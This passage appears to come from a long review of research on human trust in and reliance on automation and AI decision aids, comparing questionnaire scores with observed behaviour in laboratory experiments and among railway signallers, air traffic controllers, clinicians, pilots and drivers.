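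People rejected four-fifths of the wrong advice, but another of Berger and colleagues' results suggests that this was mostly stubbornness rather than good judgement. When the AI and the first person disagreed, a second person who had not seen the advice gave the same answer as the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. People who could consider the advice were therefore no better at telling when it was right than people who never saw it. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over ten very different tasks.

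The people in these datasets ended up with the right answer in 175 of the 340 disputed cases. Accepting all the opposing advice would have given them 210, but their relative self-reliance would then have been zero. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an aid's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. They intend their scores for aids whose errors have a pattern that people could learn to recognise.

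Individual scores are also imprecise because each is based on few cases. Over 40 decisions with the aid, the operator in the agreement example can expect to start with the right answer and receive wrong advice only five or six times, so a single decision changes her relative self-reliance by nearly 20 percentage points.

If people don't record an answer before seeing the advice, researchers can only compare the advice with the final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the share of advice people accept is then a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. In their example, an aid gives ten recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person accepts seven. If she accepts the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she accepts all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are. Their framework therefore counts acceptances of right and wrong advice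 separately, and does the same for overrides. But with two possible answers, "accepting" advice only means agreeing with it, so these counts include cases where the person would have chosen the same answer without the advice.

### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two took the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on a person's decisions did good or harm. The table gives four of the eight possible cases, with the names the review lists for each.

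| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
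| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

Following an AI's advice to correct a mistake is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, but over-reliance with a good result in the dominance view. The definitions can also disagree about a person's overall behaviour. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the operator who is right 70 per cent of the time and ignores her aid never relies on it. In the traditional view, she over-relies on 30 per cent of its wrong advice, because she happens to make the same mistakes.

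Studies that report over-reliance rates can divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis count the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones on the AI's advice, then divide by all cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For Berger and colleagues' datasets, that is 26 out of 340, or 8 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues' approach implies dividing by only the 130 of those cases in which the AI was wrong, which gives 20 per cent.

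Sixteen of the 22 studies in the review reported accuracy, the most common measure, which shows only whether people's final answers were right. Twenty studies asked people to decide before they saw the advice, so most of the studies that took the traditional view could also have reported Schemmer and colleagues' scores. Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures. They also note that 20 of the studies tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI, so researchers using a standard measure would still learn little about professionals.

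### Monitoring, response times and bodily signals

Researchers also record how closely operators check an aid, assuming that people check less when they trust more. But how often they check depends partly on the time and effort it takes. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* mentions an experiment that imposed a 30-second penalty for each check, and research suggesting that people with too little to do may check routinely. Patton separates clicking to reveal more information, which takes effort, from glancing at a display, which takes almost none. Eye trackers can record such glances without interrupting the work, but a glance at the aid's part of the screen counts as a check only if the operator is looking to see how the aid is performing.

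Response times are hard to interpret because trust can have opposite effects on them. An operator who trusts an aid may accept its recommendation quickly because she sees no need to think it over. But if the aid fails and she has to take over, she may react slowly because she was not expecting the failure. A researcher has to decide in advance which kind of response the experiment measures. The evidence on reaction times is also mixed.

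| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks or glances | Low trust | Spare time, boredom, an eye-catching display |
| Quick acceptance of advice | High trust | An easy case, time pressure |
| Slow reaction to a failure | High trust | Tiredness, another task |
| Sweating of the skin | Low trust | Stress, workload, pleasant excitement |
| Faster or more regular heartbeat | Low trust | Stress, workload |
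| Brain activity | Depends on the region and the method | Surprise, noticing an error |

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously while the operator works. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends eye tracking alongside other measures, regards brain recordings as experimental, and advises against relying mainly on skin or heart measures until researchers have validated them further. Ranes and colleagues recorded their aviators' heart activity and eye movements but did not use them to measure trust, because they consider such signals closer to stress. A pilot's pulse may rise because she distrusts the autopilot, but flying through a storm may also raise it, even if she trusts the autopilot completely.

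## How closely questionnaire scores and behaviour agree in experiments

Researchers who give participants a trust questionnaire and also record how much they rely on an aid can calculate the correlation between the two across participants, but few report it. Patton and Wickens reviewed the published correlations.

### The average correlation

The review was published as an article in 2024, and an earlier version in Patton's 2023 dissertation lists every correlation. Patton looked for articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and measured reliance by whether people agreed with the automation or switched it on. Ten articles supplied 25 correlations, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. At that average, differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the variance in reliance. The 2024 article concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely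 on it more.

A correlation of 0.15 is barely useful for predicting how much an operator will rely on an aid. If both trust scores and reliance follow a normal distribution, the operator with the higher trust score will rely on the aid more in about 55 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the two measures were unrelated.

The dissertation gives the average as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. Patton also calls it a weighted average, but 0.15 is the unweighted average of the listed values. The table shows the averages produced by other ways of combining the same values.

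| Correlations included | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 25 | 0.145 |
| All, weighted by number of people | 25 | 0.165 |
| One average for each article | 10 | 0.227 |
| Only samples of more than 20 people | 20 | 0.183 |
| Only alert compliance | 10 | 0.130 |
| Only what Patton lists as reliance | 9 | 0.210 |
| Only switching the automation on | 6 | 0.073 |

The average correlation is low however it is calculated, but the 25 correlations are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would be. Five come from one article by Chien and colleagues. Two of these describe all 360 participants, with lower and higher degrees of automation, and the other three describe groups of 120, who appear to be the same people divided into three. This article therefore carries half the weight in the weighted average. Another six correlations come from a single article. Counting each article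 once avoids this problem and raises the average to 0.23, which still leaves about 95 per cent of the variance in reliance unexplained.

The highest and lowest correlations are unreliable because they come from very small samples. The highest, 0.71, comes from Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant experiment, which had six participants. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from weakly negative to nearly perfect. The lowest, −0.23, comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people, which also gave correlations of −0.18 and −0.17. Lee's model for the same kind of plant accounted for most of the variance in automation use, but it also included past use and individual bias.

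Chance cannot explain all of the variation, however. The correlation was 0.44 in one group of 120 people and −0.22 in another of 98. Samples of that size should rarely differ so much if the true correlation is the same everywhere. The link between trust and reliance is probably moderate in some tasks and absent in others, so 0.15 may not be a good estimate for any particular task.

Some of the variation may come from averaging different behaviours. In the article by Huegli and colleagues, all three correlations between trust and compliance with alerts were negative (−0.11, −0.22 and −0.03), while all three between trust and reliance on non-alerts were positive (0.14, 0.20 and 0.13). Davenport and Bustamante found a similar but smaller difference. But Chien and colleagues found only positive correlations with compliance, so the type of response cannot explain all of the variation.

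Missing results are a further weakness. Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance. If other researchers also leave out their weak results, the published average is too high. The review's table also omits at least one stronger result, the correlation of 0.35 that Wiczorek and Manzey found between trust and responses to alerts. Neither omission alone has much effect on the simple average. Counting Wiczorek and Meyer's missing compliance result as zero would lower the average to 0.14, and adding Wiczorek and Manzey's value would leave it at 0.15.

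Nobody knows how much the many unreported correlations would change the average correlation. Most of the experiments that varied workload or accuracy reported trust and reliance separately, so the average doesn't include them. Patton asks researchers who measure both to publish the correlation, even when it isn't the subject of their study.

### Trust and where people look

Patton analysed the correlations between trust and monitoring separately. The four correlations averaged −0.14. She then excluded one (0.35) because that experiment counted clicks instead of glances. The remaining three averaged −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

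Monitoring may be more closely related to trust than reliance is, but these three correlations are not enough to establish it. Two come from the same 35 drivers, and one of those two concerns the drivers' general disposition to trust, not their trust at the time. The third comes from six people. The correlation between the drivers' trust at the time and their monitoring was −0.27, but with a sample of 35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.07.

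Later evidence also suggests a link between questionnaire scores and behaviour, but doesn't settle how strong it is. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments by researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University. People looked at an automated monitoring task less often if they had more trust based on the automation's performance. Trust based on its process or purpose showed no such relationship. This pattern makes sense because people can see at a glance whether the automation is working, but not why its designers built it. However, the researchers had noticed signs of a negative correlation in these experiments before they analysed it formally, so the meta-analysis is not an independent test.

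Trust and monitoring can also move in opposite directions over time. *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) describes an experiment in which trust rose in response to the automated agent's behaviour while people paid less and less attention to the signalling system. Growing trust may have reduced their attention, but practice or boredom could also have done so.

Trust seems to affect where drivers look. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* (2025) reports that drivers with higher trust paid more attention to displays inside the vehicle, especially while the automation was driving or handing over control. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) cite three driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two that did not.

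### When conditions change

Trust and reliance agree much more closely when researchers compare conditions instead of people. In the experiments Patton reviewed, people given a more accurate aid generally trusted it more and relied on it more. Du and colleagues, for example, found that trust, alert compliance and non-alert reliance all rose with accuracy. Bowden and colleagues found that trust and reliance changed together even when the experimenters changed only how accurate people thought the automation was.

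Average trust and average reliance can rise together even if the people who trust an aid more don't rely on it more than others do. In the invented example below, four operators each use a poor aid and then a good one.

| Operator | Trust in the poor aid (1 to 7) | Reliance on the poor aid | Trust in the good aid (1 to 7) | Reliance on the good aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% | 5 | 60% |
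| B | 3 | 60% | 5 | 80% |
| C | 5 | 40% | 7 | 60% |
| D | 5 | 60% | 7 | 80% |

Every operator trusts the good aid 2 points more than the other and relies on it 20 percentage points more. Yet with either aid, the correlation between trust and reliance across the four operators is zero. Operators C and D trust each aid more than A and B do, but the two pairs rely on it equally on average.

Pooling all eight pairs of numbers would give a correlation of 0.5, due entirely to the difference between the aids. A correlation from an experiment that varied the aid's accuracy can therefore reflect both how people differ from one another and how they all respond to a better aid.

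Even when trust and reliance both rise or both fall, they may not change by the same amount. Patton and Wickens found that higher accuracy increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with decisions, but the finding suggests that a designer who improves an aid and then surveys its users will probably overestimate how much their behaviour will change.

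Trust and behaviour can also change together when risk changes. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people drive in a simulator with automation that kept the car in its lane and at a set speed. Drivers could watch videos on a tablet but had to step in if something went wrong. During each drive of about 15 minutes, the experimenters asked them aloud eight times how much they trusted the system at that moment.

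The low-risk drive took place in sunshine. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed half their payment depended on how well they drove.

| Average per driver | Low risk | High risk | Size of change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
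| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

All three measures changed in the expected direction, and trust again changed more than behaviour. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, so the order might have affected the results. But Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, which would have worked against the decline they found. A more serious problem is that a driver may grab the wheel because the car is swerving in the rain, whatever she thinks of the automation in general. The experiment shows that risk affected trust and behaviour, but not that the drivers who lost the most trust took over most often.

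A third drive included two strong swerves into the next lane. When the swerves came early in the drive, drivers' trust dropped at once and took several ratings to recover. These drivers also watched the road more after the swerves, but this increase faded as quickly as it had appeared. Their behaviour may therefore have returned to normal before their trust did, though the difference in timing is uncertain with only about 20 drivers.

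Changes of other kinds can separate trust from reliance, as Short's raw weather data and Scharowski and colleagues' counterfactual explanations did.

### Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to compare questionnaires with behaviour among professionals. The participants were 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four runs of about five minutes. The automation was 70 per cent accurate in two of the runs and 90 per cent in the other two.

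The table gives the p-values from tests of whether the aviators' scores on the two questionnaires predicted their behaviour. None was below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Behaviour | Propensity to trust | Trust after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the automation on unprompted | .74 | .99 |
| Accepting a prompt to switch it on | .72 | .39 |
| Share of time with the automation on | Above .48 | Above .48 |

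The evidence for a link between workload and accepting prompts was strong in the main analysis (p < .001) and weaker in a second analysis designed for outcomes that vary little (p = .036). Ranes and colleagues conclude that belief and behaviour differ, and that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict how aviators will use automation.

The practical conclusion seems right, but the experiment was too small to show that trust has no effect. With one score per person, a correlation among 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. An experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.15 less than one time in ten, and would miss even a true correlation of 0.5 nearly half the time. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 four times in five would take about 350 people. These figures are rough, because Ranes and colleagues analysed each run separately, but the results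 are compatible with both no link and a link stronger than Patton's average.

The experiment also failed to reproduce the common finding that accuracy affects reliance. The aviators used automation that was 70 per cent accurate about as much as automation that was 90 per cent accurate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short to notice the difference while doing four tasks at once. Either way, the aviators had little reason to change how much they used the automation from run to run, so there was little variation in use for trust to predict.

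An earlier experiment at the same laboratory ran into a similar problem with the same two levels of accuracy. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 Army drone operators flew a simulated one-hour mission with a system that identified targets. Their scores on Jian's checklist and a second trust questionnaire were about the same whether the system was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. But operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. That item is closer to a description of what an operator would do, though with so many questions and so few operators, the difference could be luck. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggested targets, but did not report whether this differed between the groups or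 correlated with trust.

### Drones searching for survivors

Questionnaires after a task might fail to predict behaviour because trust has changed in the meantime. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) therefore had people rate their trust while they worked. In four simulated 12-minute missions, 28 people used drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. A system recommended flight paths, alternating every three minutes between good paths and poor ones that might lead a drone into smoke or out of the search area. Participants pressed keys to raise or lower their trust rating by a point, or keep it the same, on a scale from 1 to 5. A prompt appeared 30 seconds after each rating, but they could also change the rating at any time.

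In an experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, participants could accept or reject recommendations unread, or read them first. The researchers took accepting unread as a sign of high trust, reading as moderately low trust, and rejecting unread as very low trust. They compared 749 responses with the latest trust rating before each one and found a significant relationship (p < .001). People accepted recommendations unread more often when they had reported higher trust.

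The relationship was weak, although this looks like a much better result for trust ratings than the one from the aviators' questionnaires. The published figures imply a Cramér's V of about 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no association between categories) to 1 (perfect association). Cramér's V is not the same as a correlation, but 0.17 is little evidence of closer agreement than Patton's average of 0.15. The p-value is small mainly because there were so many responses.

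The test also treats the 749 responses as independent, although each person contributed about 27 of them. A participant who always distrusted the system and rejected its advice unread would add many pairs of low trust and rejection, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. For the same reason, the result does not show whether people became more willing to accept recommendations unread when their trust rose. Participants read most recommendations before responding and accepted only 23 unread, too few to say much about how high trust affects behaviour.

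During the task, participants often ignored the prompts to rate their trust until a researcher reminded them, and Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders may have added to the workload. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire after every mission, but Hartzler and colleagues did not report how well it matched their behaviour. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether ratings during a task predict reliance any better than a questionnaire afterwards.

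## What field studies of working operators found

The Army aviators were professionals, but their mistakes in the simulator had no consequences. Studying operators at their real jobs avoids this weakness, but researchers must measure both trust and reliance in the same people to find out whether the two disagree. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson asked British railway signallers about their trust and also watched them work. Other field researchers have often done only one or the other.

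### Watching signallers at work

Balfe and colleagues observed signallers three times at each of eight workstations in four signalling centres. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly the same trains. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, because three happened to be on duty twice. All were men who had used the route-setting program for at least five years, and they were free to overrule it or switch it off.

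Every five seconds, the researcher noted what the signaller was doing, which comes to 1,080 entries per observation.

| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables or delays | 11% | 3–23% |
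| Intervening | Giving commands with the trackerball or using the program's keyboard | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Calls and conversations about current traffic | 8% | 0–21% |

The average signaller spent about eight of the 90 minutes intervening. A typical intervention lasted six to eight seconds, so that signaller intervened at least 60 times. Yet only one signaller chose to work without the program. If the researchers had logged only whether it was switched on, 23 of the 24 observations would have looked the same, leaving almost no differences in behaviour that trust could predict.

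After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The last was "I trust ARS", ARS being the program's initials. The others covered things that might support trust, such as whether the program was competent and predictable, and whether the signaller understood it. On average, the signallers neither trusted nor distrusted the program, though three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. All agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves.

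Balfe and colleagues then compared these answers with the signallers' behaviour. They ranked the signallers within each workstation, to allow for differences in track and traffic, and grouped them by low, medium and high levels of each behaviour. They excluded two observations because of disruption and counted each signaller only once, which left 19 signallers. The table compares the low and high groups.

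| Behaviour | Signallers in the low and high groups | Statements with a significant difference | "I trust ARS" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 8 and 6 | 0 of 19 | No detectable difference |
| Intervening | 8 and 5 | 7 of 19 | Low group agreed more |
| Quiet time | 7 and 7 | 2 of 19 | No detectable difference |

The signallers who intervened least reported more trust. They were also more likely to say that they understood how the program works and why it makes its decisions, that it indicated what it was about to do, and that they could rely on it to work properly. The signallers who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. Those with the most quiet time found the program easier to understand, and had more confidence in its decisions when they were uncertain themselves.

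### How strong the rail evidence is

These results suggest that operators who trust an aid more also rely on it more at work, but the two groups had only eight and five people. With groups that small, average ratings must differ by about 1.25 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and overall trust differed by about 1.4. Because only large differences can reach significance in a study of this size, those that do are probably larger than the true differences.

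Among those 13 signallers, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between trust and low intervention. This figure is not comparable with Patton's laboratory average of 0.15, because leaving out the middle group makes the correlation look stronger than it is across all the signallers.

Balfe and colleagues also ran at least 57 tests, one for each pairing of statement and behaviour, and reported no correction for multiple testing. Nine results were significant, compared with about three expected by chance, but the nine are not independent. If the five men who intervened most included, by chance, two or three who disliked the program for unrelated reasons, their low ratings would show up in several statements at once. The strongest result, for the statement "I understand how ARS works", has a p-value of about .016. A standard correction for just the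 19 tests involving intervention would require a p-value below .003.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real, safety-critical systems, because the statements about competence did not separate signallers who intervened from those who didn't. But the signallers all agreed that the program performed well in normal conditions, and largely agreed that it performed badly in disruption. With so little disagreement, the statements could not separate the two groups even if competence mattered. Competence may still be the main reason all but one of the signallers used the program at all.

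The monitoring result is the opposite of the laboratory pattern, in which trust was more closely related to where people looked than to whether they used the aid. This may be due to chance, because a comparison of eight signallers with six would miss a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, about 70% of the time.

The way the researchers counted monitoring may also have hidden a link with trust. They recorded whether a signaller sat up to watch the screens or sat back. Signallers tended to sit up between interventions and sit back around quiet time, so sitting up may go with distrust and sitting back with trust. The researchers seem to have grouped signallers by total monitoring, which combines both postures, so their opposite links with trust would partly cancel out.

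A ninety-minute observation may be too short to reveal a signaller's habits. The researchers observed one man twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly on both days. The time he spent intervening differed greatly between the two sessions, and they could not explain why. The signallers rated the program after they were observed, so intervening often during the session may have lowered the trust they reported.

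### Air traffic controllers

Researchers have recorded air traffic controllers' behaviour on a much larger scale, but without asking them about trust. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning tells the controller that an aircraft is too low. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 facilities in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They compared the time of each alert with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to one another.

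About two-thirds of controllers' responses came before the alert. The last two columns of the table are estimates that apply this share to each type of facility. En route facilities handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities handle them near airports.

| Alert and facility | No response | Response before the alert | Response only after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 62% | 25% | 13% |
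| Conflict alert, terminal | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Altitude warning, terminal | 61% | 27% | 12% |

Counting only responses after the alert would make it look as if controllers hardly ever comply, because some had already told the pilot to turn before it sounded and many other situations resolved themselves. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must have already acted or no action was needed.

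Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning that they told controllers nothing useful. These figures match the share of alerts that controllers did not answer or had already dealt with. The estimate therefore seems to be based on what controllers did, so it cannot show that they were right. Better evidence that they were right is that none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as aircraft passing closer than the rules allow. Such errors are rare, though, so a few hundred alerts might not include one even if controllers were sometimes careless.

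The recordings are weak evidence about trust. Agency rules require controllers to evaluate a conflict alert at once and take appropriate action. They may decide that no action is needed, but they may not disregard the alert. A controller who checks both aircraft and sees that they will pass safely has followed the rule, but says nothing on the radio. Her silence appears in the data as "no response", as it would if she had broken the rule by ignoring the alert because she distrusted the system.

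Frequent false alerts might still make controllers slower to respond to true ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in the radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They classed 47 per cent of the alerts as false. The nuisance rate is higher because it also includes alerts that correctly identify a conflict the controller is already resolving.

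Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, since controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later. They also concluded that controllers often acted before the alert. With only five facilities to compare, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also doesn't show that controllers trusted the alerts, because a controller who finds most conflicts herself can distrust the alerts completely and still deal with true conflicts on time.

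Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists in operating theatres responded to only 3.4 per cent of alarms. As with the controllers, many alarms may have needed no response, so the figure alone does not measure distrust.

### Clinicians and diagnostic AI

Studies of clinical AI measure trust more often through ratings than through behaviour. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, many of them in controlled settings. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used ratings or other self-reports, 19 used interviews or similar methods, and 17 used behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI; some used more than one method. Strong and colleagues conclude that this research cannot show how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their observed reliance, or in which direction.

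For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely with an AI that marks suspected bleeding. The radiologists made the final decision and could disregard the AI.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed, of 65 |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 33 |
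| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 20 |
| I scrutinise a scan less thoroughly if the AI calls it negative | 4 |

Twenty-three of these radiologists said the AI helped them avoid missing a bleed, which it can do only by pointing out something they had not noticed. Yet at least 21 of the 23 did not say they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they acted on their stated trust, one would expect them almost never to change their minds when the AI disagreed with them. Perhaps they treat a conflicting alert as a reason to look again, and then rely on their own reading of the scan. A log would record any resulting change of diagnosis as reliance on the AI.

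The radiologists may also rely on the AI in ways they don't notice or don't like to admit. Only four said they looked less carefully at scans that the AI had called negative. Researchers could check this by timing each radiologist on such scans, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could match its answers to an individual's work. Del Gaizo and colleagues therefore treat the answers as perceptions, not as evidence of behaviour.

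Clinicians may trust an AI's positive and negative results to different degrees. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026), 38 of 56 clinicians who used a fracture-detection program said they trusted it to detect fractures correctly. 54 felt more confident in the diagnosis when the program found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found none. They might act on the program's positive results but double-check its negative ones, which a single trust score would not show.

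Clinicians' trust in AI also depends on how ill the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in acute care. In it, 75 per cent said they trusted AI somewhat or strongly for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44 per cent for critically ill patients in intensive care. To compare trust with behaviour, researchers would need to ask clinicians about the same kind of patient they observe them treating.

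Clinicians often judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (2026) gained confidence in a program that reads chest X-rays when its results matched their own readings or a radiologist's report. The radiologist's report is the better check, since a doctor's own mistakes can make a good program look worse than it is. Accuracy figures from a briefing also reassured some of the doctors.

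### When clinicians report their own behaviour

Some surveys come closer to measuring both trust and behaviour by asking clinicians how much they trust AI and what they do with it, but nobody observes their behaviour.

Two such surveys had different results on whether people who use AI trust it more. In *ROECSG report* (2026), a survey of 80 people in radiation oncology, AI users did not trust AI detectably more than non-users did, though they were more positive about the time it saves and how well it fits into their work. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), hospital staff who regularly used generative AI to write clinical documents trusted its accuracy more than other staff did.

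Freedom of choice might explain the difference. Most of the hospital staff who wrote documents with AI used a general-purpose consumer chatbot, which suggests that they chose it themselves. In radiation oncology, the department may choose the software, and staff can then use it without trusting it. But a sample of 80 could also have missed a moderate difference in trust.

The survey of hospital staff also found a link between trust and checking. Regular users said they checked about seven in ten of the AI's documents line by line. Those who trusted it more reported checking less completely, and those who had already found an error reported checking more completely. These answers are consistent with trust guiding reliance, but people who want to appear careful may understate their trust and overstate their checking, which would produce the same pattern even if trust were unrelated to how much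 they actually check.

Written cases let researchers observe choices without waiting for them to occur at work. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 professionals, mostly nurses, work through 21 invented cases each. They measured trust with three questions and recorded whether the professionals accepted or rejected the AI's recommendations. This gives both measures for the same people and cases, but no patient depended on the answers, so the study is more like the Army simulation than the observations in signalling centres.

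### Fighter pilots and drivers

Some aids act so rarely that an observer would have little behaviour to record. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the system. In the survey, pilots' trust was related to human factors, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

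The survey did not record what pilots did with the system. Balfe and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same omission. In that study, test pilots' trust in a prototype depended on false alarms, performance, transparency and how familiar they were with the manoeuvre it flew. The survey of operational pilots was part of a larger project. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year plan to visit air bases and follow how pilots' trust develops in service. Because the system rarely intervenes, researchers might learn more from whether having it changes how pilots fly than from its interventions.

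Drivers use their aids far more often, but researchers may decide when they use them. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times over two months. They rated their trust on Jian's checklist. Trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially.

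The researchers had asked the drivers to use the cruise control, so their use of it is weak evidence of how much they would have relied on it by choice. The rise in trust may not have been fully justified. Drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about in the manual but had not encountered on the road, and they may have encountered few of these on one route over two months.

Walker and colleagues also mention crashes that US and Dutch safety authorities have linked to overtrust in driving automation. Unless investigators have other evidence of what the driver believed, they are inferring trust from behaviour.

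The table shows which measures these groups provide and how free the operators were to refuse the aid.

| Operators | Trust | Behaviour | Freedom to refuse the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signallers | 19 statements | Observed every five seconds | Free to overrule it or switch it off |
| Air traffic controllers | Not measured | Recorded responses to alerts | Had to evaluate conflict alerts, but could decide not to act |
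| Radiologists | Survey | Their own reports | Made the final decision themselves |
| Hospital staff using generative AI | Survey | Their own reports | Apparently free not to use it |
| Fighter pilots | Survey | Not measured | The system acts by itself |
| Drivers with cruise control | Jian's checklist after repeated drives | Use on request | Researchers asked them to use it |

Only the signallers' results (first row) combine trust scores with independently observed behaviour from operators who could refuse the aid. Although the groups were small, these results are therefore the most direct evidence from real work about whether trust and reliance agree.

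### How work differs from the laboratory

Working operators often have years of experience with their aids, while most participants in experiments have an hour or two. If drivers' trust takes five drives to level off, a single laboratory session will usually measure trust while it is still changing. Walker and colleagues add that experience depends less on time or distance than on the range of situations a person has faced. A signaller who has seen the program in snow, during engineering work and on ordinary days can learn where it fails.

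Experienced operators can therefore use an aid heavily without trusting it much overall. The signallers rated their trust in the program as neutral, but they let it set most of the routes because they knew which ones it handled well. Balfe and colleagues point out that many experiments would not allow this selective use, because participants can only switch the automation on or off and cannot take over individual decisions.

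Some aids used at work are also much more accurate than those in experiments, which are often right 60 to 90 per cent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a route-setting program chooses well in 199 of 200 cases. A signaller who oversees 200 choices in an afternoon would then see one bad choice on average. A researcher who watches him for 90 minutes will learn a good deal about how often he intervenes, but almost nothing about whether he intervenes at the right moments.

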